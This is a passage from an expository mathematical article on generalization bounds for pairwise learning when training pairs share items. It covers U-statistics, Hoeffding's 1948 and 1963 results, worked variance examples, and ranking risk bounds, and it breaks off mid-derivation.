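# Generalization bounds for pairwise losses when training pairs share items

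## Learning from pairs, and why the pairs are dependent

In pairwise learning, the training loss compares two examples at a time. Applications include ranking documents for a search engine, learning a distance between photographs of faces, and training the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots towards responses people prefer. A generalization bound for such a model is a mathematical guarantee that its error on new pairs exceeds its error on the training pairs by at most a stated amount. Most such bounds assume that the training examples are independent, but training pairs usually are not, because the same document or response appears in many pairs.

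Pairs built from the same items are dependent, and four items are enough to show it. They form the six pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. Of the fifteen ways to choose two of these pairs, all but three (12 with 34, 13 with 24, and 14 with 23) have an item in common. Suppose the items are documents, and a model ranks three of them correctly but puts the least relevant one on top. Three of the six pairs are then in the wrong order, all because of one misplaced document. Three errors on unrelated pairs would be far stronger evidence against the model. The outcomes also constrain each other. Six independent yes-or-no comparisons can come out in 64 ways, but a ranking of four items without ties can produce only 24 of them, because a model that puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 must also put 1 above 3.

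With n items, each pair shares an item with 2(n − 2) other pairs, and two distinct pairs chosen at random share an item with probability 4/(n + 1). For a thousand items, that probability is only 0.4%, but each pair still overlaps with 1,996 others. In the typical case, these many small correlations make up nearly all of the variance of the average over pairs, as Hoeffding's 1948 formula shows.

### Losses and risks on pairs

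An item z usually consists of a description x and a label y, such as a document and its relevance. A pairwise loss ℓ(f; z, z′) is the penalty for model f on the items z and z′, and it does not depend on which of the two comes first. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh pair,

R(f) = E ℓ(f; Z, Z′),

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from the distribution that produced the training items. The empirical pairwise risk is the average over the training pairs. For n items Z₁, …, Zₙ and all their pairs, Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, write it as

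R̂(f) = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ ℓ(f; Zᵢ, Zⱼ), with the sum over all i ≠ j.

An average of this form, of a symmetric function over all pairs from an independent sample, is a U-statistic.

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2006) defines the ranking loss as 1 if the model f puts two items in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so the risk R(f) is the probability of misordering two random items. *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability* (Agarwal and Niyogi, 2009) includes a variant that multiplies the penalty by the difference between the two labels and counts a tie as half an error. If the labels are only positive and negative, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order. For the 0–1 ranking loss, the AUC equals 1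 − R(f)/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of positives. In metric learning, the goal is to learn a distance D that is small between items with the same label and large between items with different labels. The hinge loss in *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) is D for a same-label pair and max(0, 2 − D) for a different-label pair.

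A reward model r gives a score r(x, a) to a response a to a prompt x. Its usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss on a comparison that a won is the negative logarithm of that probability:

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Reward modeling differs from the textbook ranking problem in three ways. First, an item is a response together with its prompt, and both items in a pair have the same prompt, so the population risk is an expectation over a fresh prompt and two responses to it. Second, the label applies to the pair rather than to each item, because a person judged the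 two responses side by side. Third, the loss is unbounded unless the scores are bounded, while most of the theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

The generalization gap of the model f̂ that an algorithm picks is R(f̂) − R̂(f̂). Its excess risk is R(f̂) minus the best achievable risk, either within the class that the algorithm searched or among all models. Excess risk within the class reflects only the limits of the data and the algorithm. Comparing against all models adds the difference in risk between the best model in the class and the best model overall. If f̂ minimizes the empirical risk, its excess risk within the class is at most twice the largest difference between R(f) and R̂(f) over the class, an inequality that Clémençon and colleagues take as their starting point. The factor of two arises because the difference enters once for f̂ and once for the best model in the class.

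The empirical pairwise risk of a fixed model is unbiased even when pairs share items, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not its terms are independent. Colin and colleagues note that no other unbiased estimate from the same items has a smaller variance. Overlap affects how far the average strays from its expectation and how one can prove a limit on that deviation. A learned model is harder to analyze than a fixed one because the algorithm chose it for its low training loss, so proofs usually bound the largest gap between empirical and expected risk over the whole model class.

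### Three ways in which training pairs arise

The simplest assumption is that the learner receives N labeled pairs drawn independently of one another, though the two items within a pair may be dependent. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning Ranking*, contrasts this "distribution over pairs" with a "distribution over points", in which the learner receives n independent items and forms all N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs from them. Mohri's slides list a "dependency issue" for this second setting, which most of the ranking literature uses. *On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) points out that the pairs in practical algorithms share items, so the standard analysis of generalization error does not apply. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) starts from the same problem.

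Most preference data for reward models fit neither description. Each of m prompts has K responses, and people compare only responses to the same prompt. If they compare all of them, there are n = mK items and N = mK(K − 1)/2 pairs. The prompt blocks are independent if the prompts are. Within a block, two comparisons may share a response, and those that don't still share the prompt, so an ambiguous question makes every comparison of its answers harder. For K = 4, each block matches the four-item example, except that the three couples without a common item are now dependent too. For K = 2, each prompt contributes one pair, and the scheme reduces to independent pairs.

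The same 4,000 items give very different sets of pairs:

| Scheme | Number of pairs | Other pairs that share an item with any given one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 2,000 | 0 |
| All pairs from independent items | 7,998,000 | 7,996 |
| 1,000 prompts with 4 responses each | 6,000 | 4, plus 1 that shares only the prompt |

The standard bounds assume that the pairs are independent. Using all pairs violates this assumption because nearly eight million comparisons come from only 4,000 independent draws, so the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much can be learned from the data.

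### The standard tools

Hoeffding's inequality is the basic result on averages. If W₁, …, W_N are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then for every t > 0 their average exceeds its expectation by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2Nt²).

The chance that an average of independent bounded variables is far from its expectation shrinks exponentially with the number of variables. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which each variable can have its own range.

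The inequality can fail when the pairs are not independent. For example, 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs. With N = 499,500, the inequality would allow a deviation of 0.0017 or more at most 5% of the time. But suppose a ranking model's scores are unrelated to the labels. The model misorders half of all pairs on average, and by Kendall's variance formula for two unrelated orderings, the share of misordered pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0106. The share therefore exceeds one half by 0.0017 or more in over 40% of samples.

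McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, and let g be a function whose value changes by at most cᵢ when only its i-th argument changes. Then

P(g − E g ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

A quantity that no single observation can change much stays close to its expectation. *McDiarmid's Inequality* (Hsu, 2024) proves this by revealing the variables one at a time and tracking the conditional expectation of g. Revealing Xᵢ can move this expectation only within an interval of length cᵢ. This step uses independence, because the variables still hidden have the same distribution whatever value Xᵢ takes, so one can compare two values of Xᵢ with everything else held fixed. The argument fails for overlapping pairs, because revealing the pair 12 also reveals one of the two items in the pair 13.

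The inequality can instead be applied to the items, which are independent. Each item belongs to n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one item changes the empirical risk of a fixed model by at most 2/n. The bound becomes exp(−nt²/2). For a thousand items, the deviation therefore exceeds 0.077 with probability at most 5%. This threshold is about 45 times the one from the naive count, which is invalid because it treats the pairs as independent.

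Both inequalities apply to one quantity at a time, so covering a whole class of models requires a measure of the class's size. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labelling of many points can also fit noise. A linear scoring model with d features orders two items by the sign of a linear function of the difference between their features, so the corresponding class of functions on pairs has VC dimension d. In the classical theorem for N independent examples, the error of every function in the class exceeds its training error by at most a constant times √(V/N), where V is the VC dimension and the constant depends on the probability with which the bound holds.

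Rademacher complexity does a similar job with the data in view. Let σ₁, …, σ_N be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. For a class F,

Rad_N(F) = E max |(1/N) · Σ σₖ f(Wₖ)|, with the maximum over all f in F.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the class can correlate with random noise on a sample of a given size. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) includes an extra factor of 2 in the definition. The paper shows that bounds based on this complexity are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better, because the complexity reflects the data distribution.

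For independent pairs these tools work almost unchanged. Mohri presents a bound in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of misordering a new pair is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the share of training pairs that the model fails to order correctly by a score difference of more than ρ. The second is 2/ρ times the sum of two complexities, those of the scoring functions on the first and on the second elements of the pairs. The third is √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). The two complexities appear separately because the best difference of two noisy sums cannot exceed the sum of the best value of each.

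### Where the proof fails

The standard proof of a Rademacher bound, which Bartlett and Mendelson give for a general loss, starts from the largest gap G = max (R(f) − R̂(f)) over the class. With N independent training pairs W₁, …, W_N, replacing one of them changes G by at most 1/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, then, G stays below E G + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ, and only E G remains to be bounded. For that purpose the proof introduces an imaginary second sample W′₁, …, W′_N from the same distribution, often called a ghost sample, and puts the average loss on it in place of the unknown R(f). This can only increase the expected maximum:

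E G ≤ E max (1/N) · Σ [ℓ(f; W′ₖ) − ℓ(f; Wₖ)].

Then comes the swap. Wₖ and W′ₖ have the same distribution and are independent of all the rest. One can exchange them for any selection of indices k and leave the joint distribution exactly as it was. Each exchange reverses the sign of one bracket, so random signs σₖ in front of the brackets do not alter the expectation. Splitting the brackets gives E G ≤ 2 Rad_N, where the complexity is that of the class of losses. Every model in the class therefore satisfies

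R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad_N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With all pairs from n items, the first part of the argument still works if we apply McDiarmid's inequality to items, with a bounded difference of 2/n instead of 1/N. We can still draw a ghost sample, as n fresh items with all their pairs, but we can't swap individual pairs with their ghosts. In the four-item example, suppose we exchange only the pair 12 for its ghost. Before the exchange, the pairs 12, 13 and 14 all contained the same item 1. Afterwards, the pair 12 contains a different item in that place, while 13 and 14 keep the old one. No sample of four items could produce this set of six pairs, so the exchange changes the joint distribution, and we can no longer insert an independent random sign for each pair.

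Exchanging items does not rescue the argument. The bracket for the pair 12 is

ℓ(f; Z′₁, Z′₂) − ℓ(f; Z₁, Z₂),

and if item 1 alone trades places with its ghost it turns into

ℓ(f; Z₁, Z′₂) − ℓ(f; Z′₁, Z₂).

The joint distribution is now intact, but the new bracket mixes real and ghost items. Because it is not the old bracket with its sign reversed, we cannot factor out a random sign.

The useless ranking model gives a counterexample to the inequality itself, so no cleverer proof can establish it. Let the class consist of that model and its reverse, which orders every pair the opposite way. Both have a population risk of one half. On any sample, the empirical risk of one is below one half by exactly as much as that of the other is above it, so E G is the average distance of the misordered share from one half, which is about 0.0084 for a thousand items. Twice the Rademacher complexity, with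 a separate random sign for each of the 499,500 pairs, is about 0.0023. The supposed upper bound is therefore too small by a factor of nearly four, and the factor grows in proportion to √n.

One can always make a crude repair by matching item 1 with item 2, item 3 with item 4, and so on. A thousand items give 500 disjoint pairs, which are independent, so the whole standard proof applies to them with N = 500. For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality then gives at most a 5% chance of a deviation above 0.055, which is better than the 0.077 from McDiarmid's inequality on all the pairs. However, this method leaves 499,000 comparisons unused.

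## Hoeffding's tools for averages over pairs, 1948–1963

In 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding derived the exact variance of the average over all pairs, which shows how much the variance falls when overlapping pairs are included. In 1963 he showed that the bound for disjoint pairs also holds for this average, so the bound applies without discarding any comparisons. Later proofs for ranking and metric learning build on both results.

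Hoeffding came to the subject through rank correlation. Soon after the war, he proved that Kendall's coefficient, which compares two orderings pair by pair, is approximately normal in large samples (Fisher and van Zwet, *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding*, 2008). That work led him to the general theory of U-statistics, which he published in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). The theory covers functions of any number of observations, but training pairs involve only two.

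For a fixed model f, the pair function q(z, z′) is the model's loss on the items z and z′. Its expectation θ is the population risk R(f), and its average U over all pairs of the n training items is the empirical risk. Bounds for a whole class of models also need a maximum over f, which later authors added.

### Averaging over disjoint pairs

In the four-item example, each of the six pairs belongs to exactly one of the three splits into disjoint pairs, so with qᵢⱼ short for q(Zᵢ, Zⱼ),

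U = ⅓ · [(q₁₂ + q₃₄)/2 + (q₁₃ + q₂₄)/2 + (q₁₄ + q₂₃)/2].

The two losses inside each round bracket are independent. The three brackets depend on one another, but the proof does not require them to be independent.

For n items, let k = ⌊n/2⌋, which is n/2 rounded down. Put the items in any order π and match the first with the (k + 1)-th, the second with the (k + 2)-th, and so on. This produces k disjoint pairs, with one item left over if n is odd. Call their average loss V_π. Over all n! orderings every pair turns up equally often, and therefore

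U = (1/n!) · Σ V_π.

The next step is Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The exponential function is convex, so for any λ > 0

exp(λ(U − θ)) ≤ (1/n!) · Σ exp(λ(V_π − θ)).

Now take expectations on both sides. The items are independent draws from one distribution, so V_π has the same distribution for every ordering, and the right-hand side reduces to E exp(λ(V − θ)) for a single set of k independent pairs. From this point the usual proof of Hoeffding's inequality applies. By Markov's inequality, the probability that U − θ reaches t is at most exp(−λt) · E exp(λ(U − θ)). For a variable W between 0 and 1, E exp(s(W − E W)) is at most exp(s²/8). Each of the k pairs enters V with weight 1/k, so together they contribute at most exp(λ²/(8k)). The choice λ = 4kt makes the product smallest and gives

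P(U − θ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2⌊n/2⌋t²).

This is the bound for independent pairs with ⌊n/2⌋ in place of N. Hoeffding published it in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted in 1994) as an extension of his bounds for sums of independent variables. *Concentration-based confidence intervals for U-statistics* (2019) gives the general form for a function of m observations that takes values between a and b, which replaces ⌊n/2⌋ with ⌊n/m⌋ and divides the exponent by (b − a)².

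The detour through exponentials is necessary, because a bound on the probability that each V_π is large does not carry over directly to their average. Suppose one variable is 2t or 0 with equal probability, and a second is 0 whenever the first is 2t and the other way round. Each reaches t only half the time, yet their average always equals t. Expected exponentials do carry over, and so does any tail bound proved by way of them. *A Note on Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) uses the same rewriting to obtain a Bernstein bound, which takes the variance of the loss into account. In the form that Clémençon and colleagues give, with ζ₂ for the variance of q(Z, Z′),

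P(|U − θ| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−⌊n/2⌋t² / (2ζ₂ + 2t/3)).

This bound is tighter than the first when ζ₂ is well below its maximum of ¼, as happens when a model rarely misorders a pair.

For even n, Hoeffding's exponent is −nt², twice what McDiarmid's inequality gives when applied to the items. With a thousand items, the one-sided 5% threshold for the all-pairs average falls from 0.077 only to 0.055, the same as for the 500 disjoint pairs alone. This is because the proof shows only that U is no worse than a single V, and doesn't account for how much averaging over orderings helps. Clémençon and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own first risk bounds, which would hold unchanged for a learner that used only one set of disjoint pairs.

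### The variance formula

The benefit of averaging shows up in the variance. Let

q₁(z) = E q(z, Z′)

be the expected loss on a pair that contains the item z and a random partner. For the 0–1 ranking loss this is the item's own error rate: the probability that the model puts z and another random item in the wrong order. A document whose relevance the model badly misjudges has a high rate, and one that it scores about right has a low rate. Two variances then matter:

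- ζ₁ = Var q₁(Z), the variance that remains after averaging over one of the two items;
- ζ₂ = Var q(Z, Z′), the variance of the pair function itself.

The variance of an average of N terms is the sum of all their covariances, including each term's covariance with itself, divided by N². In the lecture notes *U-Statistics*, Ferguson (2005) sorts these covariances by how many items the two pairs share. Pairs that share no items are independent, so the covariance of their losses is zero. The covariance of a pair's loss with itself is ζ₂. If two pairs share one item, as 12 and 13 do, their losses are independent given item 1, and both have conditional expectation q₁(Z₁). Their covariance is therefore the variance of q₁(Z₁), which is ζ₁.

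Each of the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs overlaps with 2(n − 2) others. The sum of the covariances is therefore N · [2(n − 2)ζ₁ + ζ₂], and division by N² gives Hoeffding's formula:

Var U = [2/(n(n − 1))] · [2(n − 2)ζ₁ + ζ₂].

If the pairs were independent, the variance would be ζ₂/N. Overlap multiplies this by 1 + 2(n − 2)ρ, where ρ = ζ₁/ζ₂ is the correlation between the losses on two pairs that share an item. Even a small correlation has a large effect, because the number of overlapping pairs grows with n. For large n the variance is close to 4ζ₁/n, so it shrinks with the number of items instead of the number of pairs.

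For the useless ranking model, let u and v be an item's relative positions, from 0 to 1, in the orderings by score and by label. The item's error rate is u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v, which is 0 for an item at the top of both orderings, 1 for an item at the top of one and the bottom of the other, and ½ for any item in the middle of either. The variance of this rate across items is ζ₁ = 1/36, and ζ₂ = ¼. For n = 1,000, the formula reproduces Kendall's standard deviation of 0.0106.

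In practice ζ₁ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the data. For a 0–1 loss, ζ₁ + θ² is the probability that the model misorders one item with both of two random partners, and we can check whether this happens in any three items. Ferguson suggests such an estimate, itself a U-statistic over triples, for a related rank test.

### A worked example with 100 items

Take 100 documents, which form 4,950 pairs, and a model with a 0–1 ranking loss. Someone wants a two-sided 95% margin for the model's risk. Hoeffding's inequality for independent terms, with N = 4,950, gives

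√(ln 40 / (2 · 4,950)) ≈ 0.019.

The valid bound uses 50 in place of 4,950, and its margin is 0.19, ten times as wide. If the model misorders 28% of the training pairs, the first calculation gives a range of 26% to 30% for its risk, while the valid bound gives 9% to 47%.

The truth lies between these two, and the variance formula can be used to find where. Suppose ζ₂ = 0.20, the variance of a 0–1 loss with a risk of about 28%, and ζ₁ = 0.03. Individual documents' error rates then have a standard deviation of 0.17. The correlation ρ is 0.15, so if the model has misordered a document with one partner, the chance that it misorders the same document with another rises from 28% to 38%.

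| Calculation | Variance | Standard error | Effective sample size (by variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,950 pairs, wrongly treated as independent | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 4,950 |
| All 4,950 pairs, correct formula | 0.00123 | 0.035 | 163 |
| 50 disjoint pairs | 0.00400 | 0.063 | 50 |

Using all the pairs nearly halves the standard error compared with 50 disjoint pairs. The average over all 4,950 pairs has the same variance as an average over 163 independent pairs. That is over three times the number of disjoint pairs, but only about a thirtieth of the total. With 1,000 documents and the same ζ₁ and ζ₂, there are 499,500 pairs, equivalent to 1,663 independent ones. This equivalent number grows only about tenfold, in line with the number of documents, even though there are about a hundred times as many pairs.

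If the true standard error is 0.035, a nominal 95% interval of ±0.019, computed by ignoring the overlap, contains the model's risk only about 42% of the time (by the normal approximation).

The valid margin of 0.19 is nearly three times the ±0.069 given by the normal approximation with the correct standard error. Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's bound is guaranteed for every n without any approximation. The rest arises because the bound covers every loss between 0 and 1, including unfavorable cases. It allows for a standard error of up to 0.071, the value for 50 independent pairs with the maximal variance of ¼. Some pair functions come close to this. For example, if a model errs on a pair whenever at least one of the two items is corrupted, and a quarter of all items are corrupted, then ζ₁ is 0.105 and the standard error of the average over all 4,950 pairs is 0.065. No bound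 that covers every loss between 0 and 1 can therefore be much tighter than Hoeffding's, however many pairs the average includes.

A tighter bound has to use ζ₁. Clémençon and colleagues quote one from a 1999 book by de la Peña and Giné, in which the probability of a deviation above t is at most

4 exp(−nt² / (8ζ₁ + ct))

for some constant c. For small t the exponent matches that of a normal distribution with variance 4ζ₁/n, so the bound does benefit from using all the pairs. The unspecified constant makes it hard to apply to a sample of 100, and the factor of 4 costs something too. Even with c = 0, the margin in the example would be 0.10.

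### The Hoeffding decomposition

The variance formula gives the size of the error in U, and the Hoeffding decomposition splits that error into its sources. Let a(z) = q₁(z) − θ be the amount by which an item's expected loss differs from the overall average. For any pair, define a remainder w by

q(z, z′) = θ + a(z) + a(z′) + w(z, z′).

In the example, suppose one document has an error rate of 50% and another has a rate of 20%, while the average is 28%. The first three terms give a predicted loss of 0.28 + 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.42 for this pair. If the model misorders the pair, the actual loss is 1 and the remainder is 0.58. The remainder is the part of the loss that depends on the particular combination of the two items.

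Now average over all pairs. Each item belongs to n − 1 of them, so the item terms combine into a simple average:

U = θ + (2/n) · Σ a(Zᵢ) + W,

where W is the average of w over all pairs. The middle term is an average of n independent variables, to which the whole standard theory applies. The term W is still a U-statistic with overlapping pairs, but it has a special property. If we hold z fixed and average w(z, Z′) over the partner, the result is q₁(z) − θ − a(z) = 0. The remainders on the pairs 12 and 13 are therefore uncorrelated, although they share item 1, and the same goes for every other two pairs.

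The variances simply add. The pair function's own variance splits as ζ₂ = 2ζ₁ + Var w, so ζ₁ can never exceed half of ζ₂, and

Var U = 4ζ₁/n + 2(ζ₂ − 2ζ₁)/(n(n − 1)).

This is the earlier formula rearranged. Its first term comes from the items and shrinks as 1/n, and its second comes from the remainder and shrinks as 1/n².

For the 100 documents, the item term is 0.00120 and the remainder term is 0.00003. A set of 50 disjoint pairs also includes every document exactly once, so its average has the same item term. Its remainder term is 0.00280 because it averages only 50 values of w instead of 4,950. Using all the pairs nearly eliminates the remainder term but leaves the item term unchanged, so only adding documents can bring the variance below 0.00120.

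The worst case for overlapping pairs occurs when w is always zero, so that every pair's loss is the sum of two item contributions. For an even number of items, U then equals the average over any set of disjoint pairs that uses each item once, and the other pairs add no information. The effective sample size by variance is n/2 in the worst case and larger in every other case, up to a maximum of N.

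Because W is so small, U behaves in large samples like its item term, to which the central limit theorem applies. Hoeffding proved that √n(U − θ) approaches a normal distribution with variance 4ζ₁ whenever q has a finite second moment. Fisher and van Zwet date the full decomposition, which covers any function of independent observations, to an unpublished paper Hoeffding wrote in 1961. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *U statistic* credits the 1948 paper instead.

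### Degenerate pair functions

The variance behaves quite differently when ζ₁ = 0. Every item then has the same expected loss against a random partner, the item term disappears, and only the remainder is left. The literature calls such a U-statistic degenerate once θ has been subtracted. Hoeffding's own word for the case was "stationary", according to *Notes on U Statistic* (2024), a set of notes on the 1948 paper. The variance formula becomes

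Var U = 2ζ₂/(n(n − 1)) = ζ₂/N,

which is exactly the variance of N independent pairs. The standard error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 100 items and ζ₂ = 0.20 it is 0.006, the figure that was wrong in the example above.

Suppose that in a metric learning problem, items have two equally common labels and a model predicts that every pair has different labels. It errs on exactly the pairs with equal labels. Whatever label an item has, a random partner shares it half the time, so every item has an error rate of ½ and ζ₁ = 0. The errors on any two pairs are independent, even if the pairs share an item. But the errors on all three pairs formed from three items are not jointly independent, because if item 1 has the same label as items 2 and 3, then items 2 and 3 must also have the same label.

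This leftover dependence does not affect the variance, but it changes the shape of the distribution. With 100 items, the share of errors is lowest when the labels split 50–50, at only 0.005 below one half. A normal distribution with the same standard error of 0.007 would put 24% of samples below that minimum. Large deviations above one half are more common than under the normal distribution, with the share of errors at least 0.015 above one half in 5.7% of samples rather than 1.7%.

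Ferguson derives the limit for the product of two observations with mean 0 and variance σ². The average over all pairs, multiplied by n, approaches σ²(Z² − 1), where Z is a standard normal variable. This limit cannot fall below −σ² but has no upper bound. For other degenerate pair functions, the limit is a weighted sum of such terms. A confidence interval based on the normal distribution is therefore unreliable when ζ₁ is zero or close to it, even if its standard error is correct.

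Hoeffding's exponential bound still holds in the degenerate case but is no tighter there, so for 100 items the margin is still 0.19. Proving anything close to the 1/n rate requires separate inequalities for degenerate U-statistics. These inequalities also matter for losses that are not degenerate themselves, because the remainder W of every all-pairs average is a degenerate U-statistic. Clémençon and colleagues proved such an inequality for the remainders of a whole class of ranking rules at once.

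## Risk bounds for ranking from all pairs, 2003–2011

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single fixed model, but a learned model needs a bound that holds for every model in its class. The first such bounds for ranking, from 2003 and 2005, covered only items with two labels. Clémençon and colleagues then covered labels of any kind, in a 2005 conference paper and at full length in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2008. They also found conditions under which training on all pairs provably beats training on disjoint pairs.

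### Items with two labels

In bipartite ranking, every item is either positive or negative, such as a relevant or an irrelevant document, and the model should rank the positive items above the negative ones. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) presented RankBoost, an algorithm that merges many rankings into one, such as rankings from several search engines or from other people's opinions of the same films. The paper also gave a bound that holds for a whole class of ranking functions, though for a quantity that only resembles the AUC.

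Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005) derived bounds for the AUC itself in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*. Bounds on classification error cannot replace these, because two models with the same error rate can rank very differently. In one of their examples, two models score four positive and four negative items, and both misclassify two negatives by scoring them above zero. One model ranks these two negatives in the middle of the positives and orders 12 of the 16 positive–negative pairs correctly. The other ranks them above every positive and orders only 8 pairs correctly.

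Their bound for a fixed model treats the labels as given. Suppose that n₊ of the n items are positive and n₋ are negative. Given the labels, the items' descriptions are still independent, and replacing one positive item affects n₋ of the n₊n₋ pairs, so it changes the empirical AUC by at most 1/n₊. Replacing a negative item changes it by at most 1/n₋. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

P(|empirical AUC − AUC| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2(n₊n₋/n)t²).

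For 1,000 documents, the 95% margin is 0.086 if 500 are relevant, 0.14 if 100 are, and 0.43 if ten are, even though ten relevant documents form 9,900 pairs with the others. The precision therefore depends on how many documents have the scarcer label. Hoeffding's averaging argument would replace n₊n₋/n with the size of the smaller group, which is at most twice as large.

For a learned model, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the usual count of the labelings a class can produce with rank-shatter coefficients, a new count suited to rankings. The resulting bound can be considerably tighter than that of Freund and colleagues. It is still conditional on the sequence of labels, which Clémençon and colleagues point out as a restriction. This restriction matters little when the labels can be counted, but the approach requires binary labels.

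### A bound for every model in the class

Clémençon and colleagues consider ranking rules, which take the descriptions x and x′ of two items and predict which has the larger label. The learner uses only the order of the two labels, y and y′, in each training pair. The best possible rule ranks x above x′ whenever y > y′ is at least as likely as y < y′, given the two descriptions.

In the bipartite problem, let η(x) be the probability that an item with description x is positive. Sorting items by η is optimal, and the lowest achievable risk is

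R* = p(1 − p) − ½ E|η(X) − η(X′)|,

where p is again the proportion of positives. This is at most ¼, and it falls as η varies more between items. The excess risk of any other rule over the best possible one is

Λ(f) = R(f) − R* = E[|η(X) − η(X′)| · 1{f orders X and X′ against η}].

A rule therefore loses almost nothing by misordering two items with nearly equal η. This fact becomes important for the faster rates below.

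The learner picks the rule f̂ with the lowest empirical risk over all pairs. The excess risk of f̂ within the class is at most twice the largest gap between R(f) and R̂(f), so the problem is to bound a maximum of U-statistics over the class. Such a family of U-statistics is called a U-process.

Hoeffding's averaging over orderings works here too. With k = ⌊n/2⌋, and V_π(f) for the average loss of f on the k disjoint pairs from the ordering π,

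max |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ (1/n!) · Σ max |V_π(f) − R(f)|,

with each maximum over all f in the class. The inequality holds because the right-hand side allows a different worst rule for every ordering. For any increasing convex function ψ, Jensen's inequality now gives

E ψ(max |R̂(f) − R(f)|) ≤ E ψ(max |V(f) − R(f)|),

where V is the average over a single set of disjoint pairs. These pairs are independent, so one can swap them with ghost pairs one at a time and insert a random sign for each. The choice ψ(x) = exp(λx), followed by McDiarmid's and Markov's inequalities, leads to the first main result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

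R(f̂) − min R(f) ≤ 4 Rad_k + 4√(ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)),

where Rad_k is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on k independent pairs. (The paper writes it as E[R_n].) If the class has VC dimension V, then Rad_k is at most a constant times √(V/n), and so the bound is of order √(V/n).

The constants are loose. With a thousand items and δ = 5%, the second term alone is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 480,000 items. Applying McDiarmid's inequality before introducing the random signs would halve this term and cut the number of items needed to about 120,000. The bound is useful mainly for its rate, which depends on the number of items even though the learner trains on n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

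After Jensen's inequality, the proof deals only with disjoint pairs. The bound would therefore be the same for a learner with only ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs, a weakness that Clémençon and colleagues acknowledge. Overlap does not weaken the guarantee, but the proof shows no advantage to using all the pairs because it never uses the smaller variance of their average.

### How a small variance leads to a faster rate

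The first bound allows for the same random error in every rule's empirical risk. But the learner only has to compare rules. Two rules that agree on most pairs have almost the same empirical risk on any sample, so the difference between their empirical risks has much less random error than either risk alone.

To use this, let q_f(z, z′) be the loss of f on a pair minus the loss of the best possible rule. Its expectation is the excess risk Λ(f), and its average Λ_n(f) over all training pairs is the empirical excess risk. The rule f̂ minimizes Λ_n as well, since subtracting the loss of a fixed rule does not change which f comes out lowest. The Hoeffding decomposition gives

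Λ_n(f) − Λ(f) = (2/n) · Σ h_f(Zᵢ) + W_n(f),

where h_f(z) = E q_f(z, Z′) − Λ(f). The function h_f measures how far the item z, averaged over random partners, departs from the overall excess risk. The remainder W_n(f) is a degenerate U-statistic.

The key assumption, known as a variance condition, is that for some constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1, every rule in the class satisfies

Var h_f(Z) ≤ c · Λ(f)^α.

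Rules that are nearly optimal must then have a nearly constant item effect. A rough calculation shows what follows. Ignoring the remainder, the standard deviation of Λ_n(f) is at most 2√(cΛ(f)^α/n). A rule can look better than the optimal one on the training data only if the random error is about as large as Λ(f) itself. Setting the two equal gives

Λ(f) = (4c/n)^(1/(2−α)).

Rules much worse than this are unlikely to be selected. The actual proof has to cover all rules at once, so the bound includes the VC dimension and a logarithm.

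The proof also has to show that the remainders are negligible for all rules in the class at once. Because the pairs overlap, it cannot give each pair its own random sign. Instead, it gives each item i a random sign σᵢ and multiplies the term for the pair ij by σᵢσⱼ. The pair functions are degenerate, meaning that they average to zero with either item fixed, so this changes the moments of the maximum by no more than a constant factor. The proof then holds the items fixed, so that only the signs are random, and applies known concentration inequalities for sums of this form, called Rademacher chaos.

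The outcome is a tail inequality for degenerate U-processes, which generalizes an earlier one by Arcones and Giné. For small deviations it decays as fast as a normal distribution, and further out it decays more slowly. That is consistent with the skewed limits of degenerate U-statistics. For a class of VC dimension V it implies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

max |W_n(f)| ≤ C(V + ln(1/δ))/n,

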